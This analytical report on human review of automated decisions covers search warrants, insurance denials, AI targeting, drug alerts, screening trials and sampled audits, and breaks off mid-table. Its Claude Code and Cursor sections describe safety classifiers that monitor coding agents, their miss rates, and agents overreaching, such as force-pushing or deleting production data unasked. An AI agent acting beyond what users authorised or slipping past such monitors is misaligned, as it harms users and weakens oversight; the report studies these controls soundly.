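Finally, somebody has to establish that the error rate is below the threshold before the checking stops. In the example, this takes 352 audited items in a row without an error. Under the model, short checks are therefore justified only if the system's error rate is known to be low and its mistakes do limited harm. Courts, insurers and armed forces have approved items within minutes or seconds, often without meeting these conditions.

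### Three minutes for a search warrant

US police usually need a warrant from a judge to search a home. The judge reads an officer's sworn statement and decides whether it shows probable cause, a reasonable basis for believing that the search will find evidence of a crime. In Utah, officers apply through an electronic system that records when the judge opens each application and when they decide on it. *Unwarranted Warrants?* (de Figueiredo, Hashimoto and Thorley, 2025) analysed 33,465 applications from March 2017 to January 2020, reviewed by nearly 120 judges.

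Judges approved over 93 percent of applications the first time and eventually approved 98 percent. The median review took about three minutes, and judges completed one review in ten within 60 seconds.

| Decision | Applications | Median time (min:sec) | Mean time | Mean without the 17 longest reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approved | 29,817 | 2:50 | 14:23 | 6:47 |
| Denied | 2,195 | 6:54 | 108:48 | 20:51 |
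| Retracted | 1,453 | 6:32 | 64:29 | 38:04 |
| All | 33,465 | 3:03 | 22:45 | 9:03 |

An average adult can read about 700 words in three minutes. De Figueiredo and colleagues compared each approval time with the length of the officer's statement and concluded that judges skimmed or did not finish at least half of the applications they approved. Longer statements hardly took longer to review (the correlation was only 0.07). Denials took more than twice as long as approvals, which the researchers take as a sign that judges expect to approve and finish quickly if everything looks normal. But a judge who denies an application must also give a reason, which takes time.

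De Figueiredo and colleagues tested several innocent explanations that judges offered for the short times and found that they accounted for little. One was that a judge who has already rejected an application needs to check only what the officer changed. Another was that applications to test the blood of suspected drunk drivers are urgent and nearly identical. Without the drunk-driving cases, the median approval took 3 minutes 11 seconds, only 21 seconds longer than with them.

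The Utah judiciary disputes the study. It told KSL NewsRadio that it had pointed out inaccuracies in the data almost a year before publication and that the researchers had chosen not to correct them (*Researchers question time spent approving search warrants. Utah Judiciary disagrees with conclusions*, 2026). The judiciary's own data showed that judges spent an average of about 12 minutes on each warrant.

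An average of 12 minutes and a median of three can both be correct, as when a judge spends 3 minutes on each of nine warrants and 93 minutes on a tenth. A few very long reviews can raise the average sharply, and some of them may be applications that a judge opened and forgot. Removing 17 reviews of more than 60 hours each reduced the study's overall average from almost 23 minutes to 9. The Salt Lake Tribune's *New data show Utah judges are often spending less than three minutes* reported the same pattern in state data for the year starting in April 2017. The average was about eight minutes, but judges approved nearly 60 percent of the warrants in under three. The judiciary's average is therefore consistent with the finding that a typical review is short, although errors in the data might still refute that finding.

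The study also does not show that judges have become less careful. It cites a 1985 study by Van Duizend and colleagues, who observed 84 warrant proceedings and found a median length of 2 minutes 12 seconds. The methods differ too much for an exact comparison, but short reviews existed long before electronic warrants. In Utah, the number of applications per day rose from about 27 in 2017 to 37 in 2019. That added to the judges' workload but does not prove that they gave each application less time.

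The catch rate is also unknown, because de Figueiredo and colleagues had no independent measure of how many applications deserved approval and could not obtain the text of the denied ones. But they read a random sample of approved applications and found some that were too vague, lacked corroboration or contained important errors that the judge had missed. Probable cause is a fairly low standard, so most applications may have met it.

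Judges seldom learn about their mistakes. A defendant can challenge a warrant in court, but Utah's court administrator told The Salt Lake Tribune that such challenges were rare, and several judges had never seen one. If the police search an innocent person's home and find nothing, there is usually no criminal case in which to challenge the warrant. A bad warrant harms the person searched, just as missed errors in the model harm someone other than the reviewer.

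More time would expose only some kinds of error. In 2020, police in Louisville, Kentucky, shot Breonna Taylor in her home during a raid. According to press reports cited by de Figueiredo and colleagues, the judge who approved the warrant had signed five such warrants within 12 minutes. A slower reading might have revealed that the officer's statement gave little or no evidence that police needed to enter without knocking. But the researchers also say investigations found false sworn statements, and a judge who sees only the statement cannot easily detect a lie in it.

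### 1.2 seconds for an insurance claim

In March 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that doctors at Cigna, a large US health insurer, had denied over 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna's PxDx software compared the treatment on each claim with a list of diagnoses that justified it, and sent mismatches to a company doctor for denial. Former employees said doctors signed these denials in batches without opening the patients' files, and one described clicking through 50 in 10 seconds.

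300,000 denials take 100 hours at 1.2 seconds each and would take 25,000 hours at 5 minutes each. A former executive who helped develop the system told ProPublica that reviewing every denial by hand would have meant hiring many more doctors. Cigna also sent its doctors monthly scorecards of how many cases they had handled.

Cigna had previously dealt with the same shortage of time by paying small claims, because that was cheaper than processing a denial in the ordinary way, which could cost a few hundred dollars. For one nerve test, it had paid every claim without looking at the patient's file. Cigna estimated that adding the test to the PxDx list would produce more than 17,800 denials a year and save about $2.4 million. Nobody examined the files under either policy, but the new one could shift the cost of mistakes from the payer to patients.

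Cigna replied that PxDx is simple sorting technology that involves no algorithms or AI. It said the process applies to about 50 low-cost tests and procedures, takes place after treatment, and automatically pays 94 percent of the claims it covers. Doctors can resubmit a denied claim with a corrected diagnosis code, and patients treated within Cigna's network should not receive a bill. The company also said that a physician individually reviews the mismatched claims, which arrive in groups of no more than 50 (Becker's, *Cigna hits back on ProPublica report ‘riddled with factual errors’*). In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), a court filing summarising both sides' positions, Cigna called the 1.2-second figure inaccurate but did not give another.

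A careless signature does harm only when the matching rule is wrong. The lawsuit that followed alleged that about 80 percent of appealed denials were overturned, as Axios reported in *AI lawsuits spread to health*. That rate can't be applied to all denials, because people with strong cases are more likely to appeal. Cigna expected only 5 percent of patients to appeal. If both figures are right, successful appeals would amount to 4 percent of denials, or about 12,000 in 300,000. Some of those denials may have been correct given the information the doctor had, and some patients with good cases never appealed.

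One patient's case shows that a longer review can also fail. Cigna refused to pay $350 for a blood test that had confirmed the patient's vitamin D deficiency. On appeal, a second Cigna doctor reviewed the case and upheld the denial because the records showed no previous deficiency. An independent reviewer later decided that the test was justified, and Cigna paid. If the independent reviewer was right, the second doctor made the mistake because of faulty reasoning rather than too little time.

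Patients sued Cigna in California in 2023, and in March 2025 Judge Dale Drozd allowed part of the case to proceed. According to *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (Courthouse News, 2025), the health plans required a medical director to decide whether treatment was necessary. Cigna argued that it complied because its doctors used the software. Drozd rejected the idea that an algorithm could decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". But he dismissed the claim that Cigna had wrongly denied benefits, because the plaintiffs had not identified plan terms that entitled them to payment. At this stage, he was deciding only whether their allegations were plausible.

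The case was still unresolved in August 2026, when one of the three remaining plaintiffs left it under a *Joint Stipulation* (2026). In the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), the parties reported that Cigna had produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents. They proposed that the plaintiffs ask the court by 29 October to let them represent other patients, and that Cigna respond by 11 January 2027. The existing schedule set the trial for 30 November 2027. A similar case is under way in Connecticut. The documents and testimony may establish how long the doctors spent on each claim.

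### Seconds per target

In April 2024, the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine that the Israeli army had used an AI system called Lavender to mark people as suspected militants during the war in Gaza. Anonymous intelligence officers told him that they had sometimes spent about 20 seconds on a target before authorising a strike, mainly to confirm that the person was a man, although they knew the system was wrong in roughly 10 percent of cases. The army denied using AI to identify militants and said that its rules required analysts to examine each target independently.

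If the officers' account is accurate, their approval was a nominal check on whether a man was a militant, because they looked only at his sex. Spending longer on that detail would not have helped. But the figure comes from testimony rather than a log of review times like Utah's, and it does not show how often officers followed this practice.

*How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that in the 2026 war with Iran, US and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 in the first month. They used the Maven Smart System, an AI-enabled platform for intelligence and command. Former officials said the AI systems had largely worked as programmed, but the people behind them may have been unable to keep up.

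A rate of 1,000 strikes in 24 hours, or one every 86 seconds, doesn't show how long anyone spent on each target, because many people can review targets in parallel and planners may have examined some of them long before the war. If each target took two hours to examine, 250 people working eight hours each could have reviewed all 1,000 in a day. Calculating the time spent per target would require knowing how many people reviewed targets and how many hours they worked, including before the war.

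The deadliest known error of the campaign may have had little to do with speed. On the first day, a strike hit a school in Minab, in southern Iran, and reportedly killed more than 120 children. *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026) traces the basic problem to a military intelligence record that nobody had adequately updated after the site changed. A reviewer could have studied that record for an hour without learning that it was out of date. Comparing it with a recent image might have quickly revealed the error, but a reviewer under time pressure is less likely to look for such an image.

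Evidence on whether AI has made targeting safer is also thin. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an analysis for Airwars, which tracks civilian harm in war, examined early US use of AI targeting in Somalia. It found that civilian harm increased when the military introduced AI and found no evidence that AI reduced it. The timing alone does not show that AI or hurried review caused the increase.

After Minab, US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *Targeting Overhaul* (2026). An automated check could flag an outdated record faster than a person, but only if it can tell the record is outdated.

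## Exception-only review

When reviewers cannot properly examine everything, an organisation can have them examine only some items. In exception-only review, a trigger selects these flagged items and sends them to the reviewer. The trigger may be a fixed rule or a model that estimates each item's risk.

### The trigger's catch rate times the reviewer's

The process stops a bad item only if the trigger flags it and the reviewer then refuses it. If *t* is the share of bad items that the trigger flags, and *r* is the share of those flagged bad items that the reviewer refuses, then

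overall catch rate = *t* × *r*

Suppose the trigger flags 50 of the day's 1,000 items, including 8 of the 10 bad ones, and the reviewer refuses 6 of those 8. The overall catch rate is 0.8 × 0.75, or 60 percent. Four bad items take effect, but the reviewer saw only two of them, so even a perfect reviewer would raise the overall catch rate only to 80 percent.

The value of *r* has to be estimated from flagged items. A trigger tends to catch errors with obvious signs, which are probably easier for people to catch too. A reviewer who refuses 75 percent of the bad items in the queue might do much worse on the ones the trigger missed.

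Reviewing only the items flagged by a fairly crude trigger can catch more errors than having an overstretched reviewer check every item. In Lijo's model of checking time, if finding an error takes 5 minutes on average, a reviewer finds 9 percent of errors at 28.8 seconds per item and 85 percent at 9.6 minutes. Reviewing 50 flagged items at the slower pace takes as long as reviewing all 1,000 at the faster pace, and it catches more bad items if the trigger flags at least 11 percent of them. A random selection of 50 would include about 5 percent of the bad items, so the trigger needs to be only about twice as good as chance.

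A good trigger may also make the reviewer more alert, because people are more willing to report errors when errors are more common. In a queue where 8 of 50 items are bad, the reviewer sees a bad item 16 percent of the time, compared with 1 percent in the whole stream.

### Missed errors and false flags

Exception-only review can fail because the trigger misses a bad item, or because it flags so many good items that the reviewer has little time for each or starts to dismiss them all. A more sensitive trigger misses fewer bad items but flags more good ones.

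Suppose the trigger gives each item a suspicion score. As in the earlier example of a reviewer's impressions, good items average 0 and bad items average 2, with a standard deviation of 1. The trigger flags every item that scores above a threshold, and one reviewer divides 480 minutes equally among the flagged items. The chance of finding an error again follows Lijo's formula.

| Items flagged | Bad items flagged | Minutes per flagged item | Share of flagged bad items stopped | Bad items stopped, out of 10 |
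|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.5 | 9% | 0.9 |
| 505 | 9.8 | 1.0 | 17% | 1.7 |
| 165 | 8.4 | 2.9 | 44% | 3.7 |
| 50 | 6.2 | 9.6 | 85% | 5.3 |
| 9 | 3.0 | 53 | nearly 100% | 3.0 |

Raising the number of flags from 50 to 165 sends the reviewer about 2 more bad items and 113 more good ones. The reviewer then has less than a third as much time for each item and stops fewer bad items in total. With only 9 flags, the reviewer catches almost every bad item in the queue, but 7 of the 10 bad items are never flagged.

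Only a better trigger or more reviewing time improves both sides of the tradeoff. If the average score of bad items were 3 instead of 2, a queue of 50 would contain 9 of the 10 bad items, and the reviewer would stop 7.7 of them.

### A simulated reviewer who tires

More flags do harm in this example only because they leave less time for each item. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, finds a similar peak in a simulation where the reviewer gets tired instead. The simulation uses 125 actions that a coding agent might propose. Turan labelled 83 of them as dangerous, meaning that a person should approve them or that nobody should allow them. Fixed rules and an AI model gave each action a risk score, and actions above a threshold went to the simulated reviewer. The chance that this reviewer judges a dangerous action correctly is

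*r*(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − *C*))

Here ℓ is the number of actions the reviewer has received so far, and *C* is their capacity. The reviewer makes no mistakes up to *C* actions, then loses 2 percentage points of reliability with each further action, down to a minimum of 20 percent. With a capacity of 25, reliability reaches that minimum at the 65th action.

| Reviewer's capacity | Safest share of actions to escalate | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through if all are escalated |
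|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |

With a capacity of 50, the safest share to escalate rises to 72 percent. If the reviewer never tired, escalating almost everything would be best under Turan's assumptions, because letting a catastrophic action through counts as 50 times as bad as a false alarm and the risk scores separated safe from dangerous actions poorly.

Turan chose the shape of the fatigue curve without fitting it to measurements of real people, so the simulation shows only what would happen if reviewers tired in this way. With a gentler curve, escalating everything could again be safest. The simulated reviewer also never recovers, even after a break. Two thirds of the test actions were dangerous, whereas in ordinary work a reviewer would spend most of their limited capacity on harmless ones.

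Turan also had three AI personas, standing in for human reviewers with different attitudes to risk, label the same 125 actions. The cautious persona labelled 45 of them safe, while the pragmatic one labelled 87 safe. The share of dangerous actions that a trigger catches therefore depends partly on who decides which actions are dangerous.

### Drug alerts that doctors override

Prescribing software is an example of a system that gives reviewers too many flags. It checks each prescription against the patient's allergies, other medicines and test results, and alerts the doctor to possible problems. A doctor who overrides an alert approves the flagged prescription. In a 2006 review of earlier studies, van der Sijs and colleagues found that doctors overrode between 49 and 96 percent of drug safety alerts.

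Like any approval rate, these override rates don't show how many of the decisions were correct. In a 2014 study of outpatient care by Nanji and colleagues, doctors overrode 53 percent of alerts, and the researchers judged an average of 53 percent of those overrides appropriate. About 25 of every 100 alerts therefore ended in an override that the researchers considered inappropriate.

The breakdown by type is more worrying than the average. Doctors overrode 77 percent of allergy alerts and 78 percent of alerts about doses for patients with poor kidney function, even though the kidney alerts were far more likely to deserve attention. The researchers judged 92 percent of the allergy overrides appropriate, but only 12 percent of the kidney ones. Removing most of the allergy alerts and keeping the kidney alerts would be a sensible remedy, though doctors who see fewer alerts will not necessarily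 read each one more carefully.

Most high override rates are measured over a single period, so they cannot show that scrutiny declines over time, though they are often taken as a sign that it does. Ancker and colleagues tested for a decline in a 2017 study of 112 primary care clinicians. The clinicians were about 30 percent less likely to accept a reminder for each additional one they received in the same visit. Acceptance was also less likely when alerts were repeated. But when the researchers followed a newly introduced alert, they found no evidence that clinicians grew less responsive to it over time. Scrutiny of these alerts seems to depend on how many arrive together and how often they repeat, so it could be low from the first day.

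### The Swedish mammography trial

Two radiologists normally read every screening mammogram in Sweden. The MASAI trial tested whether AI could be used to decide which scans need two readers. It randomly assigned more than 100,000 women to ordinary double reading or to a procedure in which software scored each scan's cancer risk from 1 to 10. Two radiologists read the scans that scored 10, and one read the rest. The software also marked suspicious areas on the image.

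Hernström and colleagues reported in 2025 that the AI-supported procedure in the trial detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under double reading. It needed 44 percent fewer readings, while false alarms rose from 1.4 to 1.5 percent.

Screening can find more cancers without missing fewer, because some of the extra ones might never have caused harm. Gommers and colleagues (2026) therefore counted the cancers that came to light between screenings. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the double-reading group. The difference could be due to chance, but the result showed that the AI procedure was not materially worse. The AI-supported procedure caught 80.5 percent of cancers, and double reading caught 73.8 percent.

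This is strong evidence that a trigger can direct people's attention well, because the groups were random and later diagnoses revealed errors that the radiologists had missed. However, the trial did not test exception-only review in its pure form. A radiologist still read every scan, so a cancer that the software scored too low lost its second reader but kept its first. If *r*₂ is the catch rate for flagged items and *r*₁ the catch rate of the lighter check on the others, then

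overall catch rate = *t* × *r*₂ + (1 − *t*) × *r*₁

For example, if the trigger flags 80 percent of the bad items, two readers catch 90 percent of those, and one reader catches 70 percent of the unflagged bad items, the readers catch 86 percent overall. If nobody read the unflagged items, they would catch 72 percent. The marks on the images may also have helped the radiologists, and the trial cannot separate their effect from that of assigning readers by risk.

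### How Claude Code's auto mode works

No human reads the actions that auto mode in Claude Code lets through, and many actions run without a check by the classifier. In October 2026, Anthropic announced that auto mode would also become the default in most of its other Claude apps.

| Action | What auto mode does |
|---|---|
| Reading or searching files, planning, and commands covered by a user's narrow standing rules | Runs it |
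| Writing or editing files inside the project folder | Runs it |
| Shell commands, web requests, use of outside tools, starting other agents, and changes to files elsewhere | Sends it to the classifier |

Anthropic lets edits to the project through because programmers can inspect and undo them later with version control, which records each change to the code. Auto mode suspends some of the users' standing rules, such as permission to run any Python command, because they would let the most dangerous commands skip the classifier.

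The classifier first makes a quick decision to allow or block an action, with instructions to block when in doubt. If it decides to block, it reviews the same information again, reasoning step by step, and can reverse the decision. It sees the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't talk it into approving something. But it may lack context as a result. If the agent acts on a job that the user never named, the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked up the job's name or made it up.

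Anthropic tested the classifier on 10,000 real actions from its employees' sessions and on 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond what the user authorised.

| | Harmless actions blocked | Overreaching actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

The second stage reduces false alarms from 85 to 4 per 1,000 harmless actions, but the classifier then misses more than twice as many overreaching actions. Anthropic might accept this because a larger share of blocks would be justified. If 1 action in 1,000 were dangerous, about 1 block in 90 would be justified with the first stage alone, compared with about 1 in 6 with both stages.

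With only 52 cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be between about 9 and 30 percent. The cases also came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards, so the test excluded overreach that nobody noticed, which the classifier might miss more often.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the action as dangerous but wrongly classified it as authorised by the user. For instance, a user might ask the agent to clean up a pull request, and the agent might force-push, which overwrites the shared history of the code. The force-push is related to the request, but the user did not authorise it. Anthropic tried to fix this by changing the classifier's instructions, but found no change whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

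### What happens after a block

In the simple form of exception-only review, a person decides on each flagged item. Auto mode usually returns the block to the agent instead, with an instruction to find a safer approach and not to work around the block, so the user may never see it. A false alarm then leads to another attempt by the agent rather than an interruption for the user, but a person reviews even fewer actions than the classifier flags.

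Claude Code returns to manual approval after three blocks in a row or twenty in one session. If no user is present, as in an automated process, it stops. At a false alarm rate of 0.4 percent, an agent doing only harmless things would need about 5,000 checked actions to be blocked twenty times, so a session that reaches the limit quickly is probably unusual. Under manual approval, a person decides, and in Anthropic's experiment people refused only 13.6 percent of dangerous commands. Users might be more careful after a series of blocks than during a stream of routine prompts, but the experiment did not test that.

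Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI agents, has a similar system. Gomes and McPeak report in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* that its classifier blocks about 4 percent of the actions it reviews, and that about 7 percent of chats include at least one interruption for the user. Unlike Anthropic's classifier, Cursor's can open project files before deciding, which helps when a harmless-looking command runs a dangerous script.

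A block rate, like an approval rate, does not measure how many dangerous actions got through. Gomes and McPeak tested the classifier on 6,122 labelled examples from internal sessions. They added artificial cases because the worst actions are too rare in normal use. They also repeated cases to find ones where the classifier's decision changed, but they give no miss rate.

A flag also has to lead to an effective response. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, had an AI model analyse 95 failed runs by groups of AI agents. In 31 percent of the runs, an agent, tool or checker had flagged a problem, but no response removed the error. The study left out runs where a flag led to a successful repair, because it included only failures, so it cannot be used to estimate how often flags work.

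### Flagged sessions in manual and auto mode

In Anthropic's comparison of flagged Claude Code sessions, 6.3 percent of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. All the sessions came from accounts that had agreed to let the company use their data. A model scored the severity of any harm from 0 to 10, and harm that scored at least 7, such as deleting rows from a production database, counted as serious. Auto mode also had a lower rate of such harm at every other severity level Anthropic tested.

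These percentages are shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions, so they can differ even when the two modes are equally safe. Suppose each mode has 10,000 sessions, of which 24 contain serious harm, and the safety systems flag all 24. If they also flag 357 harmless manual sessions and 976 harmless auto sessions, the shares are 6.3 percent for manual mode and 2.4 percent for auto mode. This could happen if auto mode sessions are longer and contain more actions that look suspicious. If the safety systems instead flag more harmless sessions in manual mode, the comparison understates the advantage of auto mode.

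Users also chose their own mode. Those who kept manual approval may have done so because they worked on important systems, where mistakes cause more damage. Or they may have been more cautious than average, in which case the result favours auto mode more than it appears to.

To estimate reliably how much harm auto mode prevents, Anthropic would need to assign the mode at random and count serious harm across all sessions. Publishing the number of sessions used to calculate each percentage would also help.

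### Meta's reviews of product risk

Human assessors at Meta used to review nearly all of the company's new features and updates for risks such as violating privacy or harming minors, and a change could not launch without their approval. NPR's *Meta plans to replace humans with AI* (2025) reported, based on internal documents, that the company planned to automate up to 90 percent of these assessments.

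Under the new process, the product team fills in a questionnaire and usually gets an instant decision from an AI system, which lists the risks and the requirements for addressing them. The team itself then confirms that it has met the requirements. People still review some projects, such as those with new kinds of risk, but no longer by default, and the product team decides whether to request human review.

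This makes the trigger depend on the people whose work it is meant to check. A serious risk reaches a human assessor only if the team recognises and reports it, and if the team's answers then lead to a manual review. If each of these two steps happens 80 percent of the time, only 64 percent of serious risks reach an assessor, who may also make mistakes. According to NPR, Meta judges product teams partly on how quickly they launch. Zvika Krieger, a former director of responsible innovation at the company, said that most product managers and engineers are not privacy experts and that Meta does not primarily evaluate them on privacy. Krieger also said that some earlier self-assessments had become "box-checking exercises that miss significant risks".

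Meta replied that it was automating only low-risk decisions, kept human expertise for new and complex issues, and audited the automated decisions on projects that no person assessed. If the audits use random samples, they could reveal risks that the trigger misses. But the documents showed that Meta was also considering automation in sensitive areas, including AI safety and risks to young people. Katie Harbath, who worked on public policy at Facebook for ten years, saw a case for automation because "humans can only do so much in a period of time", though she thought people still had to check the systems.

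In October 2025, Meta laid off more than 100 employees from its risk organisation, according to The Week's *More than 100 risk team employees let go amid AI push* (2025), which cites the New York Times. Michel Protti, Meta's chief privacy officer for product, told staff that replacing individual manual reviews with a more automated process had produced "more accurate and reliable compliance outcomes".

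Such job cuts can cancel the main benefit of exception-only review, which is more time for each flagged item. In the 1,000-item example, a reviewer with a full day for 50 flagged items catches 85 percent of the bad ones. If the organisation also cuts reviewing time by 90 percent, each item gets less than a minute and the catch rate falls to 17 percent. Meta has not published how many manual reviews remained for each assessor, so it is unclear whether something similar happened there.

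By March 2026, Meta's stated goal was to make manual review the fallback rather than the default. Protti (2026), in *How AI Is Ushering in the Next Era of Risk Review*, writes that Meta carries out tens of thousands of risk and compliance reviews a year and that AI makes a first pass in most cases. Experts "double check" for accuracy and concentrate on new and high-impact problems. Checking every result would be closer to item-by-item approval than to exception-only review. If the experts check only some results, it matters how they choose them. Protti says the system finds risks earlier and applies standards more consistently, but gives no figures for the risks it or the experts miss.

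Meta has published figures for a neighbouring task, moderating users' posts. In November 2026, employees complained to the Guardian that AI moderation removed posts it should have left up and often misunderstood nuance, especially in languages other than English. Meta replied, as quoted in *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026), that its newer systems made 13 percent fewer mistakes than people on average when acting against posts that broke its rules, and found 10 percent more violations. Both accounts may be true, since an average can improve while results in some languages get worse. Neither is enough to judge how well the product reviews work, because a risk in a new feature may not become visible until millions of people have used it.

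## Sampled audits

Reviewers can use a sampled audit to estimate how many bad items a trigger misses. They cannot estimate this from flagged items alone, because nobody reads the unflagged ones. Every item has the same chance of selection in a random sample, so the sample's error rate is a fair estimate of the error rate in the whole stream.

In the earlier example of a trigger that flags 8 of the day's 10 bad items, the other 2 are among the 950 unflagged items. An auditor who samples those at random and recognises every error will find, on average, one bad item for every 475 audited. This is slow, but reviewers can't find these two errors by reading the queue more carefully, because the queue contains only flagged items.

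### Estimating an error rate and catching errors

Audits are far better at estimating how often a system makes mistakes than at catching particular mistakes so that somebody can correct them.

If 10 of 1,000 items are bad, a random sample of 50 has about a 40 percent chance of including at least one of them. Each bad item has a 95 percent chance of being left out, so the chance that all 10 are left out is about 0.95¹⁰, or 60 percent. On average, the sample contains 0.5 bad items.

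Over 20 working days, the auditor examines 1,000 of 20,000 items and can expect to find 10 of the 200 bad ones. Ten errors in 1,000 audits give an estimated error rate of 1 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about 0.5 to 1.8 percent. The organisation knows the error rate to within a factor of about two, but 190 bad items remain uncorrected.

The precision of the estimate depends almost entirely on the number of audits, not on the share of items audited. If the system had produced 2 million items, a thousand audits would give nearly the same interval but catch only 1 in 2,000 of the bad items. An auditor who samples at random must examine half of all items to catch half of the bad ones.

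These figures assume that the auditor recognises every error. An auditor who notices only half of them will report half the true error rate, so an organisation also needs to know what share of errors the auditor catches.

### Food-aid payments

Each month, states draw a random sample of cases from the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), which helps poor households in the United States buy food. State auditors re-examine the files, interview the households again and collect new information. The federal government uses the results to estimate each state's payment error rate, the money overpaid or underpaid as a share of all benefits. Under a 2025 law, states with a rate of 6 percent or more must start paying part of the benefits themselves in October 2027, which could cost some of them over a billion dollars a year.

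To lower the rate, states have to catch errors before they pay. In preauthorization review, an experienced worker checks selected cases at that stage. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (Chohlas-Wood, 2026) simulated three ways of directing these checks, using audit records from 48 states and the District of Columbia. Of these 49 jurisdictions, 27 started with a rate of 6 percent or more.

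| Method | Jurisdictions brought below 6 percent, out of 27 |
|---|---|
| An AI system flags specific discrepancies for a worker to check | 19 |
| A statistical model ranks cases by risk, and a worker searches them for errors | 25 |
| Both: flags first, then ordinary searches of unflagged cases | 26 |

Where both methods reached the target, searching by risk alone typically cost about seven times as much as the combination.

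Much of this advantage follows from the assumptions, because the simulation did not run a real AI tool. Chohlas-Wood assumed that a worker needs 10 minutes to search one part of a case, such as earned income, and has a 50 percent chance of correcting any errors there. Checking a flag takes 5 minutes, 80 percent of flags are real, and the worker corrects 80 percent of the real ones. An hour spent on flags therefore corrects about 7.7 errors. An hour of ordinary searching covers six parts of cases and, even if all six contained errors, would correct those in only three on average. The combination remained cheaper in most jurisdictions when Chohlas-Wood varied these numbers, but only a trial with real case files could show whether AI flags are this good.

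The simulated AI system also could not flag an error that left no trace in the file, such as income from a job the applicant never mentioned. In Massachusetts, workers ran out of detectable errors before the state's error rate fell below 6 percent. Flags alone were enough to get below 6 percent in between 14 and all 27 jurisdictions, depending on which kinds of error the system could detect. States know about undisclosed income only because their auditors re-interview a random sample of households.

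### The rule of three

An audit that finds no errors does not show that the error rate is zero. If the true rate is *q*, the chance that *k* randomly chosen items are all sound is (1 − *q*)^*k*. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of *q* at which this chance falls to 5 percent:

(1 − *q*)^*k* = 0.05, so *q* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*k*) ≈ 3/*k*

Statisticians call this the rule of three. The 3 closely approximates the natural logarithm of 20. A day with 50 clean audits shows only that the error rate is probably below 6 percent. In Lijo's example, checking stops being worthwhile below an error rate of 0.85 percent. The organisation needs 352 clean audits to show that the rate is probably that low, which takes just over seven days at 50 a day.

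A good system can easily fail this test. A system with a true error rate of 0.5 percent, which is below the threshold, has only a 17 percent chance of producing 352 sound items in a row. A plan that allows one error fails good systems less often but needs about 560 audits to support the same bound. Both figures again assume a perfect auditor. If the auditor misses half the errors, 352 clean audits show only that the rate is below about 1.7 percent.

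The bound also applies only to the system and the work that the auditor sampled. Lijo requires the 352 clean audits to be "on this kind of task", so the count restarts from zero when the system takes on a new task. It also restarts when the developer replaces the model, because the new model may make different mistakes and audits of the old model's output are not a random sample of the new one's. An organisation that uses one system for five tasks needs 352 clean audits of each, or 1,760 in total. At 50 audits a day, that takes about 35 working days, so the organisation would never finish if the developer replaced the model every month.

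Pooling the tasks would be quicker but misleading. If an auditor spreads 352 clean audits evenly over five tasks, each task gets about 70, which is only enough to show that its error rate is below about 4 percent. Earlier audits still have some value if there is good reason to think the new model resembles the old one. But those audits can't provide evidence of the resemblance, and an update can improve a model on average while making it worse at one task.

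### How audits weaken

Good results are a natural reason to audit less. A survey in 2010 and 2011 by the Food Safety and Inspection Service (FSIS), which inspects US meat and poultry, estimated that 1.66 percent of market hog carcasses carried Salmonella after chilling. According to FSIS's *Maximum Line Speed Under the New Swine Slaughter Inspection System* (2026), the agency ended its Salmonella verification sampling for market hogs because it found this rate too low to justify the cost. This may have been a sensible use of money, but the agency also gave up a routine test that could have revealed a later increase. Reducing audits without ending them also makes the error rate harder to estimate. If the auditor in the example examines 10 items a day instead of 50, a month of audits might find 2 errors in 200 items, which is consistent with any error rate from about 0.1 to 3.6 percent.

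An auditor with a daily quota can also meet it faster by choosing short, familiar items. Leaving out one kind of case can bias an error rate, as the public SNAP records show. They omit households that auditors found ineligible, and the error rate Chohlas-Wood calculated from them was lower than the official rate in 52 of 53 jurisdictions. This omission is disclosed and serves a different purpose, but avoiding difficult items introduces the same kind of bias, and a larger sample does not remove it.

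Auditors who know the first decision may be swayed by it, or by what they have been told about it. Dror, Charlton and Péron tested this in *Contextual information renders experts vulnerable to making erroneous identifications* (2006). They gave five fingerprint examiners each a pair of prints that the examiner had judged to match years earlier, but said the pair came from a notorious false match. Three now said the prints did not match, one could not decide, and only one gave the original answer. Five people are too few to measure the size of the effect, but hiding the first decision from the auditor usually takes little effort.

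Finally, an audit may find problems that nobody fixes promptly. In February 2021, after two fatal crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, federal auditors made 14 recommendations to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies US aircraft. The FAA agreed with all 14, but Fierce Electronics' *Federal audit of Boeing 737 Max certification questions lack of FAA oversight* reported that the agency planned to act on 13 of them between the end of 2022 and the end of 2025. Some changes to certification take years, and until they are made, another audit would mostly find the same faults.

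### Switching rules in industrial inspection

Factories have long had a way to reduce audits and still be able to restore them. In acceptance sampling, a buyer inspects a random sample from each batch and accepts or rejects the whole batch based on how many bad items the sample contains. The US military standard MIL-STD-105, first issued in 1950, and its international successor, ISO 2859-1, set out three levels of inspection and rules for switching between them.

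The table gives the standard plans for a batch of 1,000 items when the buyer considers an error rate of 1 percent acceptable. The last two columns follow from the binomial distribution.

| Level | Items sampled | Bad items allowed | Chance of acceptance at a 1% error rate | Chance of acceptance at a 5% error rate |
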